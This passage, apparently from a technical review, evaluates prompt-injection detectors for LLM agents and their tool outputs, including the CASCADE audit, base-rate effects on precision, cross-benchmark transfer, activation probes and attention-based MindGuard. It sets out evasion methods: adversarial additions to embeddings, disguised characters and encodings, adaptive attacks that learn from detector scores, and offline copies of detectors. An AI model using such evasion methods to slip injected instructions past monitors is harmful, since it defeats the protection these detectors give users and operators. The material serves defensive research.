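Several classifiers using gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored harmful texts below harmless ones more often than above them. Those using the other two models did better but still lost much of their accuracy. Some of the additions had been found on a different embedding model, so keeping the choice of model secret is not a reliable defence. The tests didn't cover tool text or distance from a centroid, so they don't show how much such additions would lower the recall of a detector like Zeph's.

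#### Removing the common direction

The correction that Liang and colleagues propose is to subtract the average embedding and scale the result back to length 1:

$$e' = \frac{e-\mu}{\lVert e-\mu\rVert}$$

An example with two texts embedded by sentence-t5-base shows why this should help. If their specific parts are at right angles, the texts are only 0.29 apart before the correction because they share the common direction, and the addition reduces this to 0.21. The correction removes the shared part, so the distance becomes 1 with or without the addition. This is an ideal case, since a real addition can also change the specific part.

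In a test on sentence-t5-base, the correction greatly reduced the loss of AUROC and in some cases eliminated it. The paper shows this result in a graph and gives no numbers in the text. The correction also improved the classifiers' AUROC on texts without additions. Standardizing each number in the embedding looks like a similar fix, but it gave little protection and sometimes made the classifiers worse. Normal texts vary little in the common direction, so dividing by that small spread magnifies the effect of the addition.

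The same magnification might help an anomaly detector, because a text unusually far along the common direction would stand out. This follows from the geometry, but it needs testing.

The correction costs little at run time, and about 100 texts were enough to estimate the common direction. But it changes every distance, so the operator has to set the threshold again. If two texts have a similarity $s$ and both lean equally in the common direction, their corrected similarity is

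$$s' = \frac{s-\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

On sentence-t5-base, two texts with a similarity of 0.96 would have a corrected similarity of about 0.86, so their distance would rise from 0.04 to about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.10, the detector would accept the pair before the correction and flag it afterwards.

Later work has tested the correction for usefulness but not against attacks. Ren and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original paper, compared subtraction with a variant that removes everything in the common direction:

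$$e' = \frac{e-(e\cdot\hat\mu)\hat\mu}{\lVert e-(e\cdot\hat\mu)\hat\mu\rVert}, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

The variant clearly improved classification in 29 of the 38 models and clearly harmed none. The gains were small, at most 0.69 percentage points across tasks in a closer comparison of five models. A more drastic correction, which gives the embeddings equal spread in every direction, lowered all five models' average scores by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

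The average embedding was almost the same in English as across ten languages, so one estimate may work for several languages. It changed more when each text was preceded by an instruction to classify it, so operators should estimate the average with the prefix the detector uses.

Neither paper tested an attacker who adapts to the corrected embeddings. Such an attacker could look for additions that work in the directions that remain after the correction, so the evidence so far supports the correction only as a remedy for the additions already found.

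### Altered characters and encodings

An attacker can also disguise the text, for example with lookalike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters or an encoding that makes it look like nonsense. A detector is useful against such text only if its embedding model processes it much as the agent's model does, and often it doesn't. An altered word becomes a different series of tokens, and a small embedding model may have been trained on few examples like it. The agent's model is usually far larger and may still recover the instruction.

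The effect of disguising an attack, for example by encoding it, depends on the detector. Disguised text is less similar to stored attacks, so a detector that compares new text with them may miss it. A detector that measures distance from normal output may flag the same text, because normal output, such as a weather report, rarely contains encoded passages. If the passage is only a small part of a long page, the surrounding text can still dilute it enough to hide it.

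The usual defence is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the detector scores it. Unicode defines a method for replacing many variant characters, such as full-width letters, with ordinary ones. A program can also delete invisible characters and decode common encodings. Zeph 0.22.4 removes Unicode's format characters, most of which are invisible, from tool definitions when a server registers its tools and again whenever the list changes.

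Normalisation works best if the agent receives the normalised text too. If only the detector does, the agent's model may still respond to something in the original that the detector never scored. But normalisation can damage legitimate text. Removing invisible characters can break Persian spelling, which uses one to separate letters, and some emoji, which need another to join their parts. Unicode's standard normalisation leaves a Cyrillic "а" distinct from the identical-looking Latin letter. A program could replace such lookalikes, but it might corrupt genuine Russian words.

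No list of encodings can be complete, because a capable model can decode forms that the list's author didn't anticipate. The amount of text that normalisation changes can also be a useful warning. For example, a forecast that loses 200 invisible characters is worth inspecting even if its embedding looks normal. No published work appears to measure how much recall normalisation restores to an embedding detector.

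### Learning from the detector's answers

An attacker who sees a detector's score as well as its verdict can tell how close a failed attempt came and keep the changes that help. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested four detectors against adaptive attacks in which the attacker received the score and verdict after each attempt. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against the other. Google's Model Armor, one of the four, is proprietary, and the rest are trained classifiers based on BERT.

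These results don't directly measure similarity detectors, but there is little reason to expect similarity detectors to do better. Many of the successful attacks had no obvious signs of harm or of an attempt to override the user, so the tested detectors could not have flagged them without many more false alarms. Similarity scores would probably miss these attacks too, as they would other harmlessly worded instructions.

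#### Retraining

Developers can add each newly discovered attack to the reference set or retrain the classifier on it, but this does little against new kinds of attack. Adding attacks written like ordinary business messages to the reference set will also cause more false alarms on genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues compare the problem with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, and only against the types of attack included. Developers would have to repeat this training as attackers changed their methods.

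#### Hidden scores and query limits

An operator can easily hide the detector's score, which deprives attackers of useful feedback, but this is not enough by itself. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario tested, even with limited information and feedback.

An attacker may also be able to build a good copy of the detector. Many embedding models are public, and anyone can call a public tool to collect its normal outputs. If two normal outputs have an average similarity of 0.5, two centroids computed from separate sets of 100 outputs will have a similarity of about 0.99. The attacker can then test texts on the copy, with full access to its scores and no query limits. For much the same reason, Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the detector's current state. A reference set drawn from private emails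 would be harder to copy.

Limits on the number of attempts do help when the attacker has to use the real system. If a detector has a recall $R$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets past it is

$$1-R^k$$

With a recall of 95%, the chance that at least one injection gets through is 40% after 10 attempts and 90% after 45. Blocking a source after its first few flagged texts therefore meaningfully reduces the risk, unless the attacker can easily switch to new accounts or web pages. These figures assume the attacker gets no feedback, and one who learns from each result would need fewer attempts.

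Adaptive attacks are also starting to need less computation. *AutoDojo* (2026) improves planted instructions with a few queries to a language model that runs offline, instead of a large search. The benchmark tested ten defences, including filters. Five of them had almost completely stopped the usual fixed attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The adapted attacks regained some success against all five except Progent.

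Some attackers may want the detector to raise an alarm. Kloft and Laskov describe attackers who send junk to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off. *Passing the Test You Trained On* evaluates a setup in which flagging an output either drops it or stops the task. Anyone who can place suspicious-looking text in a shared document could then prevent the agent from using that document. Removing only the suspicious passage would limit the damage, if the detector can locate it.

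#### What counts as an adaptive test

Researchers use "adaptive" for tests of very different strength. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adjusts its attacks to make the target model obey them more often, without giving the attacker the detector's scores or examples of harmless text. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker were trying to evade the detector.

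*SIEVE* (2025) tested an attacker with more knowledge, a language model that received the defence's scoring policy and threshold and rewrote each attack once. The attack success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%, while the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 43.8% to 38.4%. The small rise in attack success is encouraging, but the test does not rule out a larger one after repeated attempts with feedback. *PIShield* (2025) reports few misses even when the attacker has full access to the agent's model and the detector, but its detector classifies a language model's internal vectors, not the output of a separate embedding model.

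We know of no adaptive test of an embedding-similarity detector for tool text. A useful one would give the attacker the embedding model, the reference set and the threshold, and would count an attack as successful only if it passed the detector and the agent then followed the injected instructions. The threshold would have to keep false alarms at a rate operators could accept, because a detector that flags everything would also stop every attack. For detectors that keep updating their centroid, the test would need to run over hundreds of outputs, since a single poisoned output cannot show how far the centroid can drift.

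## What do published accuracy figures say about use in practice?

A detector can perform much worse in use than its published figures suggest, even if no attacker adapts to it. This is partly because most tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does, and partly because the way researchers assemble a test can make attacks easier to recognise. The best-documented case is CASCADE, the layered defence for MCP that compares text with 565 stored examples. Its two developers audited their evaluation in 2026 and released CASCADE's decision on every text. Their audit, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, corrects several of their earlier claims, including the claim that overlap between the test and the stored examples had not inflated the results.

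### When does a text count as flagged?

CASCADE first uses a rule module to look for suspicious patterns in a text. An embedding stage then converts the text's similarity to the stored examples into a risk score from 0 to 1, using bge-small-en-v1.5, a small public model that produces 384 numbers per text. A policy stage combines this score with the rule module's output and allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. The operator can also have a language model review some of the referrals.

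The developers tested CASCADE on 5,000 texts, 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless. Without the language model, it allowed 1,525 texts, blocked 51 and referred 3,424. Recall and the false-positive rate require a yes-or-no result for each text, so the developers had to decide whether to count a referral as a flag. The table shows the results of the same run calculated both ways.

| Measure | Referrals count as flags | Only blocked texts count |
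|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| False-positive rate | 11.70% | 1.51% |
| Precision | 94.88% | 54.90% |

CASCADE achieved the recall in the middle column by sending 68.5% of all texts to a person. Without that figure, its recall and the false-positive rate in the last column would make it look excellent.

CASCADE would refer a smaller share of texts in ordinary use, because 70% of the test texts were attacks. The published counts imply that it referred 94% of the malicious texts and 10% of the harmless ones. If attacks were rare, it would therefore refer about a tenth of similar traffic, and nearly all of the referred texts would be harmless. At 1,000 tool outputs a day, that is still about 100 referrals to check.

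The false-positive rate of 1.51% comes from 23 harmless texts, all blocked by an output guard meant to stop leaked passwords and keys, not by the embedding stage. The test included no outputs, so the program gave the guard the first 100 characters of each input instead. Words like "password" triggered the guard, for example in a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

Most of CASCADE's correct blocks were also specific to the test. Of the 28 malicious texts it blocked, 24 were among the first 48 inputs, during a warm-up period with different thresholds. When 12 of those 24 texts appeared again later, CASCADE referred them instead of blocking them. Its decision on a text therefore depended partly on when the text arrived.

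### What can a detector learn from the way a test was built?

About two thirds of the 5,000 records consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool call. The developers used the four wrappers that contain suspicious phrases only for malicious texts, and the neutral fifth only for harmless ones. A rule based only on the wrapper therefore catches 72.84% of all attacks in the corpus with no false alarms. That is better than the 93-pattern rule engine that the developers tested separately, which caught 61.05% and flagged 6.05% of the harmless texts.

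Nearly every wrapped text also appears in the corpus without its wrapper, so the developers could compare CASCADE's decisions on the two versions. The wrapper raised the share of malicious texts flagged from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered the share of harmless texts flagged from 21.2% to 3.2%.

On the 1,255 distinct texts without a wrapper, CASCADE had a recall of 85.84% and a false-positive rate of 21.13%. These figures are the best available estimate of its performance on new text, but it may do worse because its developers chose its thresholds using the same corpus.

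#### Overlap with the reference set

The stored examples include four duplicates, and 412 of the 561 distinct ones (73%) appear word for word in the test. A detector that compares texts with stored examples has an advantage on texts it has already stored. Removing the 609 shared records from the test takes away this advantage but also makes the test easier, because nine in ten of those records have no wrapper. The two effects offset each other, so recall changes only from 94.77% to 94.94%.

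A fairer comparison uses only malicious texts without a wrapper. CASCADE flagged 92.41% of the 303 that were also in the reference set and 83.18% of the 642 that were not. The developers did not choose the shared texts at random, so other differences may account for part of the gap. Being in the reference set brought no similar benefit for harmless texts, as CASCADE flagged 21.77% of the shared ones and 19.01% of the rest.

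CASCADE also missed 23 of the 303 attacks even though it had stored identical copies. The developers can't fully explain such misses because the program did not record the combined score that the policy stage used to make its decisions.

#### Splits that separate whole tasks or sources

Detectors without a reference set can also have inflated test results. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained a neural network on sentence embeddings of the inputs agents sent to MCP tools and the responses they received. The data covered 80 tasks. The AUROC was 0.992 when sessions were split at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and 0.891 when the test contained only new tasks. A version that used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the response length, fell from 0.898 to 0.640. With the random split, the network could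 partly rely on recognising the task.

Even the 0.891 figure may overstate how well the network detects attacks. Eight language models produced the harmless sessions in this dataset, but the attacks all targeted one model, glm-4-flash. The network may have learned something about glm-4-flash's style, since the embeddings include the inputs that model wrote for the tools.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar drop for classifiers that use a language model's internal vectors instead of separate embeddings. Across 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, the AUROC was 0.996 when every collection contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training. Another classifier identified which collection a text came from 96.6% of the time. Mattsson and colleagues' perfect scores on tool descriptions have not been checked against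 a collection left out of training, and all of their malicious descriptions came from one benchmark.

### How much did CASCADE's embedding stage contribute?

To measure what one stage adds, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove the stage and repeat the test with everything else unchanged. The CASCADE paper presented its three configurations as an ablation: rules alone, the pipeline with the embedding stage, and the pipeline with both the embedding stage and the language model. The audit found that the rule engine tested alone was a different program from the rule module inside the pipeline. The table counts referrals as flags.

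| Component | Malicious texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule engine | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| Rule module inside the pipeline | 83.53% | 52.66% |
| Pipeline without the language model | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Pipeline with the language model | 94.77% | 11.70% |

The rise in recall from 61.05% to 94.77% therefore has at least three possible causes: the different rules, the embedding stage and the policy stage. The developers never ran the pipeline without the embedding stage, so its contribution to the rise is unknown.

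The rule module flagged 801 harmless texts, more than half of all the harmless texts. Together, the embedding and policy stages cleared 750 of these but flagged 127 others. They also caught 468 attacks that the rules had missed, and missed 77 that the rules had caught. The two stages thus helped mainly by correcting an oversensitive set of rules, and the extra detections were a smaller benefit.

The embedding scores can't show how much each part of CASCADE contributed to its results. CASCADE adjusts some of the scores according to the review threshold before recording them, so recalculating the results at other thresholds would be misleading. The policy stage also uses the rules' output.

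The false alarms give some evidence about the embedding stage. The pipeline flagged 143 harmless texts that the separate rule engine had passed, and the developers read eight of them at random. Four were ordinary requests, including questions about repairing a cracked pipe and finding a company's customer-service number. Three of those four had embedding scores of 0.51 or 0.52, above the review threshold of 0.36. The developers suspect that the embedding comparison responds to the form of short questions. That would be a serious problem for a chatbot but less so for a tool that returns tables. Eight texts are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

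Adding the language model changed no result in the table, but it changed how flagged texts were handled. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, and 1,443 of those texts were malicious. This cut the share of texts waiting for a person from 68.5% to 38.6% and added about 2.5 seconds to each review. It also increased the share of harmless texts blocked without human review from 1.51% to 4.73%. The model classified 90 texts as not malicious, but the policy stage applied none of these verdicts. Applying them would have cleared 57 harmless texts and let through 33 attacks.

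### From error rates to precision

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common attacks are, but precision does. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that are attacks, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. Among all texts, a share $\pi R$ consists of attacks that the detector flags, and a share $(1-\pi)F$ consists of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

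$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose an operator uses CASCADE on 100,000 texts, 100 of which are attacks, and CASCADE's error rates are the same as on the test texts without wrappers. It would flag about 86 of the attacks and about 21,109 (21.13%) of the 99,900 harmless texts. Only about 86 of the 21,195 flagged texts would be attacks, a precision of 0.4%.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the test's harmless texts included general questions that few tools would return. The next table shows how precision changes with attack frequency at CASCADE's error rates and at the lower error rates of two hypothetical detectors.

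| Share of texts that are attacks | CASCADE on texts without wrappers | 90% recall, 1% false positives | 90% recall, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When attacks are rare, reducing false positives improves precision far more than raising recall does. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 8.3%. Raising recall to 100% increases precision only to 9.1%, whereas reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead increases it to 47%.

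For at least half of the flagged texts to be attacks, the false-positive rate must be no higher than

$$F = \frac{\pi R}{1-\pi}$$

With 90% recall and one attack per 1,000 texts, this limit is 0.09%.

Shire and Kim (2026) made the same calculation in *PIDS-Bench* for a fine-tuned text classifier with an F1 score of 98.8%. Its precision would be 89.3% if one prompt in ten were an attack, 43.1% at one in 100 and 7.0% at one in 1,000.

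#### Precision also depends on the harmless examples

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that examine the record of a finished session for signs that a planted instruction has taken over the agent. They found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, and that no evaluation varied this share.

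They then tested several detectors of their own. One was a logistic regression that used counts of the tools called and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the outputs. Its AUROC was 0.879. They set its threshold to flag 80% of attacked sessions in the training data. On the test data, it flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of the others. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every attacked session it flagged.

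The 19.2% false-positive rate is an average over two kinds of harmless session: the detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which were chosen because they are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A published false-positive rate is of little use unless the developer describes the harmless examples, and an operator whose agents do unusual work is likely to see more false alarms than in a test on simple tasks.

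### Unseen tools and new benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial agent sessions in which a language model generated both the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. The sessions cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks, and each domain has its own tools. They tested some of the detectors on domains absent from training and on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded sessions from five language models. The table gives the AUROCs.

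| What the detector uses | Familiar AgentDrift domains | New AgentDrift domains and tools | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.739–0.862 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.639–0.736 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Words in each step | 0.999 | 0.980–0.996 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
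| Embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 0.904–0.959 | 0.481 | 0.956 |

#### Detectors that rely on tool names

Knowing which tools the agent called improved detection on familiar domains but worsened it on new ones, where the detector that used the sequence of tools fell from third place to last. To find out when this reversal happens, Abbasi and colleagues kept the domains the same and hid a growing share of the tool names. The advantage of knowing the tools disappeared once about half of the calls involved unknown ones. With all the names hidden, the sequence detector's AUROC was 0.674, while the detector that used only behaviour stayed at 0.830.

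The cause was the single vector that the sequence detector uses for every unknown tool. No training session contained an unknown tool, so training never gave that vector a useful value. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved the problem. The AUROC with all names hidden rose to 0.794, and the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% instead of climbing to 73.7%.

Operators connect new MCP servers and providers replace old tools, so a detector tested only on tools it was trained on could outperform a simpler one at launch but do worse a few months later.

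#### The step-embedding detector

The detector in the last row of the table is the closest to those covered here. It writes each step as text, with the tool's name, inputs and output, and embeds this text with all-mpnet-base-v2. A small neural network then scores the whole series of steps. Abbasi and colleagues based the detector on DriftNet, a published design whose code is not available. Their detector is a trained classifier that runs after the session ends, so its results apply only indirectly to a detector that measures an output's distance from a centroid before the output reaches the model.

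On familiar domains, the embedding-based detector flagged 79.6% of attacked sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Its precision would be about 94% if 2% of sessions were attacked, so it avoided the logistic regression's precision problem. It also worked better with unknown tools, because the embedding model processes a new tool's name as ordinary text and the detector therefore has no untrained input. Its AUROC stayed above 0.9 in every new domain.

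Its threshold did not carry over to new domains, however. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% in the medical domain, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% in the web domain. At a 2% attack rate, precision in the web domain could then be at most 16%, even if the detector caught every attack. In banking and email, the problem was instead recall, which fell to 34.5% and 62.0%. The embeddings still separated most attacked sessions from harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted. An operator would have to reset the threshold for each new domain, which requires at least some harmless sessions from that domain.

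The step-embedding detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.481. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same design on other AgentDojo tasks, it reached 0.956. So the design can represent AgentDojo's sessions, but what it learned from AgentDrift did not transfer to them.

The detector's recall also depended on the length of tool outputs. Adding 1,200 characters to the output that carried the attack reduced recall from 79.6% to 53.1%. The researchers did not test whether the attacks would still have worked on the agent in these longer outputs.

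#### Why results do not transfer

None of the other detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo either. The word-based detector's results suggest that the detectors learned wording specific to one benchmark. That detector was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, since both benchmarks contain obvious verbal clues. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A detector can learn these phrases without learning how a hijacked agent behaves, and they don't appear in AgentDrift.

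AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither benchmark, did much better. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B. Its developer, Meta, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so this result may overstate its accuracy somewhat. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would still be only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, precision at that rate would be 32.0% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

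Text classifiers that screen individual tool outputs have similar difficulties. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared 15 released detectors, with thresholds set to give each a 1% false-positive rate on each test. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. These had the same format as the test texts and came from the same generator, though none contained the exact attacks used in the test.

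A further comparison suggests that the form of the training texts matters more than which attacks they contain. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts. When the researcher placed the attacks in product records from an online shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, at 82.2% and 100%. The audit of its training data found no attacks from either benchmark.

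The lesson probably also applies to detectors that compare text with stored examples, although Horizon-Labs and PIGuard don't work that way. If the stored attacks are short prompts and the new text is a long database record, their embeddings will reflect the differences in topic and format even when the attack is the same. Examples in the format of the operator's own tools are therefore likely to be more useful than a longer list of bare attacks.

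### False alarms on harmless text

A detector that rarely flags ordinary prose in tests may still flag many harmless tool outputs. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of clean outputs from the agent benchmark AgentDojo and 66.9% from another, τ-bench. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change.

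False alarms disrupt users more than one would expect from the false-positive rate, because one flagged output can stop a whole task. ProtectAI-v2 would have blocked 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks. Other detectors had almost no false alarms, including both versions of Prompt-Guard-2, which would have blocked at most 2.1%. Detectors that often flagged clean outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, so false alarms are fairly predictable. They are also easy to measure, because doing so requires no attacks.

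#### Harmless text about security

Shire and Kim tested whether detectors flag harmless prompts that mention topics such as security or system prompts. None of their seven detectors compares embeddings with a reference set. The one with the F1 score of 98.8%, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa-v3, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that mentioned such topics. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies flagged 46.2% of the 872. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates for everyday traffic. They are more relevant to an agent that handles security tickets than to one that fetches forecasts.

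Whatever the threshold, none of the three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained reached an F1 score of at least 95% while flagging at most 10% of the difficult harmless prompts. Many of the DeBERTa-v3 classifier's false positives had high scores. In one training run, it gave about a third of the difficult harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more.

Training on harmless examples reduced false positives only on text much like those examples. Shire and Kim trained on 419 additional harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts written in the same way, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 prompts from public collections. Storing more harmless examples in an embedding detector's reference set could have the same limitation, although nobody appears to have tested this.

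#### Disguised text, specialist subjects and new formats

The same three classifiers detected 96.5% to 98.8% of attacks disguised with number substitutions, lookalike letters or invisible characters. But their training data included all three kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect new kinds.

A single average across subjects would hide errors that classifiers make on particular specialist subjects, and these errors differed between classifiers. A small neural classifier based on DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 43.5% of those phrased in the language of programming. It also flagged 25.4% of harmless legal texts on average, though this rate varied widely between training runs. The word-frequency classifier caught 91.6% of the programming attacks but flagged 25.2% of the harmless legal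 texts.

Changing the format of prompts also caused errors. Shire and Kim placed some of the difficult harmless prompts inside JSON, the data format that many tools return. The DeBERTa-v3 classifier flagged 71.9% of them, compared with 38.3% of the full set in its original form. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and leaving only the values reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with recall nearly unchanged. But at a threshold strict enough for 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

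### Figures a defender should ask for

An operator can start from the number of false alarms that staff have time to check. If agents read 50,000 tool outputs a day and staff can check 50 false alarms, the false-positive rate must be at most 0.1%. The following figures would show whether a detector can meet such a limit and still be useful:

- The false-positive rate on clean outputs from the operator's own tools, with the number of outputs tested and the share of tasks that would stop. A test without any false alarms needs about 3,000 outputs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. After 100 outputs, it could still be 3%.
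- Recall at the threshold that meets the limit, for each type of attack. The developer should have chosen the threshold without using the test data. An AUROC is no substitute, because it averages over thresholds that would produce far too many alarms.
- The shares of harmless and malicious texts that the system allows, blocks and refers to a person, as well as the share it fails to score.
- Precision at several attack frequencies, such as one in 100 and one in 10,000, with a description of the harmless texts used.
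- Results on tasks, tools and data sources that were absent from training, and the number of test texts that also appear in the training data or reference set. A simple baseline that reads only the format or a few common words would show how easy the test is.
- For a layered defence, the change in recall and false positives when the developer removes only the embedding stage. Releasing the scores and decisions for each text would let others check that everything else stayed the same.
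- Recall against an attacker who adapts to the detector, with the number of attempts allowed and the information the attacker receives.

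## Do a model's internal signals reveal what text embeddings miss?

An embedding detector scores text separately from the agent's model, so its score can't show whether the agent is about to obey a planted instruction. As the agent's model reads, it computes vectors called activations for each token at each layer, and these depend on everything in its context, including the user's request. Detectors can use these activations, as well as attention, the weights that determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones.

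### Activations before and after the outside text

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced TaskTracker, an early detector of this kind. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads only the user's request $u$, and the detector records the activations of the last token, $h(u)$.
2. The model reads the request together with the outside text $x$, and the detector records $h(u,x)$.
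3. A logistic regression classifies the difference, $\Delta = h(u,x) - h(u)$, as clean or poisoned.

The researchers trained this classifier on harmless instructions planted in encyclopedia paragraphs and included no real attacks. On test data that included malicious requests, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of six open models, all of which have since been superseded.

They also planted questions on the same topic as the user's own. The clean texts contained the same questions as part of the prose, not as requests. In a small model, Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC was about 0.6 in the early layers and about 0.99 in later ones. The later layers apparently encode whether a question is a request or just part of the text. However, the planted questions all followed the same introductory phrase, so a text classifier might have separated the two groups too.

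Another experiment varied the developer's instructions. The model had to summarise chat logs, which are full of instructions meant for someone else. On Mixtral 8x7B, a version of TaskTracker that measures distances gave an average of 0.55 for clean texts and 1.57 for poisoned ones. The chat logs averaged 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation, and 0.54 when it firmly told the model to ignore any instructions there, although an embedding of the logs would have been the same in both cases.

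Even so, TaskTracker detects whether an injection is present, but not whether it worked. Its distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task.

#### Shortcuts in tests on tool outputs

A linear classifier on activations, usually called a probe, can learn the wrong features, just as a text classifier can. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes on AgentDojo's tool outputs with six open models. In the usual test, where the harmless examples come from other points in the attacked conversations, the probes scored AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. But a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths reached 0.91 to 0.98. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already found a similar weakness in an agent that works from screenshots.

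Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its clean twin, which is the same point in the same task without the injection. They also tested harmless notices formatted like the attack, and harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The usual probes flagged most of these. Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the probes' training data removed most of the false alarms. The table shows the median share of texts flagged across the six models at the default threshold.

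| Text | Familiar applications, usual training | Familiar applications, added examples | New applications, usual training | New applications, added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

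The improved probe missed 42% of the unformatted attacks in new applications. It still ranked these attacks above their clean versions better than the usual probe did (an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78), so part of the problem was the threshold, which no longer fit because the scores had shifted, as they had with the step-embedding detector.

### Which text influenced the tool call?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, use attention to detect tool poisoning. They expect a tool call to depend mainly on the user's request and on the description of the tool being called. If another tool's description has a strong influence on the call, that tool may be poisoned. MindGuard checks each call after the model has written it but before the client sends it:

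1. It divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier tool outputs. It also separates the name of the called tool from the values passed to it.
2. It combines the attention weights from all layers, giving the middle layers the most influence. It then removes tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean, known as attention sinks.
3. For each part of the context, it squares the weights that link that part to the call and adds them up. Squaring reduces the effect of many tiny weights. One weight of 0.3 contributes 0.09, while thirty weights of 0.01 contribute only 0.003 in total.
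4. For each tool $s$ that the model did not call, it divides that tool's sum by the sums for the user's request $u$ and the called tool $c$:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{w(s)}{w(u)+w(c)}$$

5. It flags the call if any ratio exceeds the threshold, and names the tool with the high ratio as the source.

If the request has a sum of 0.5 and the called tool has 0.3, an unrelated tool with a sum of 0.04 gets a ratio of 0.04 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.05. If a poisoned description has a sum of 0.5, the request has 0.2 and the called tool still has 0.3, the poisoned description gets a ratio of 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0.

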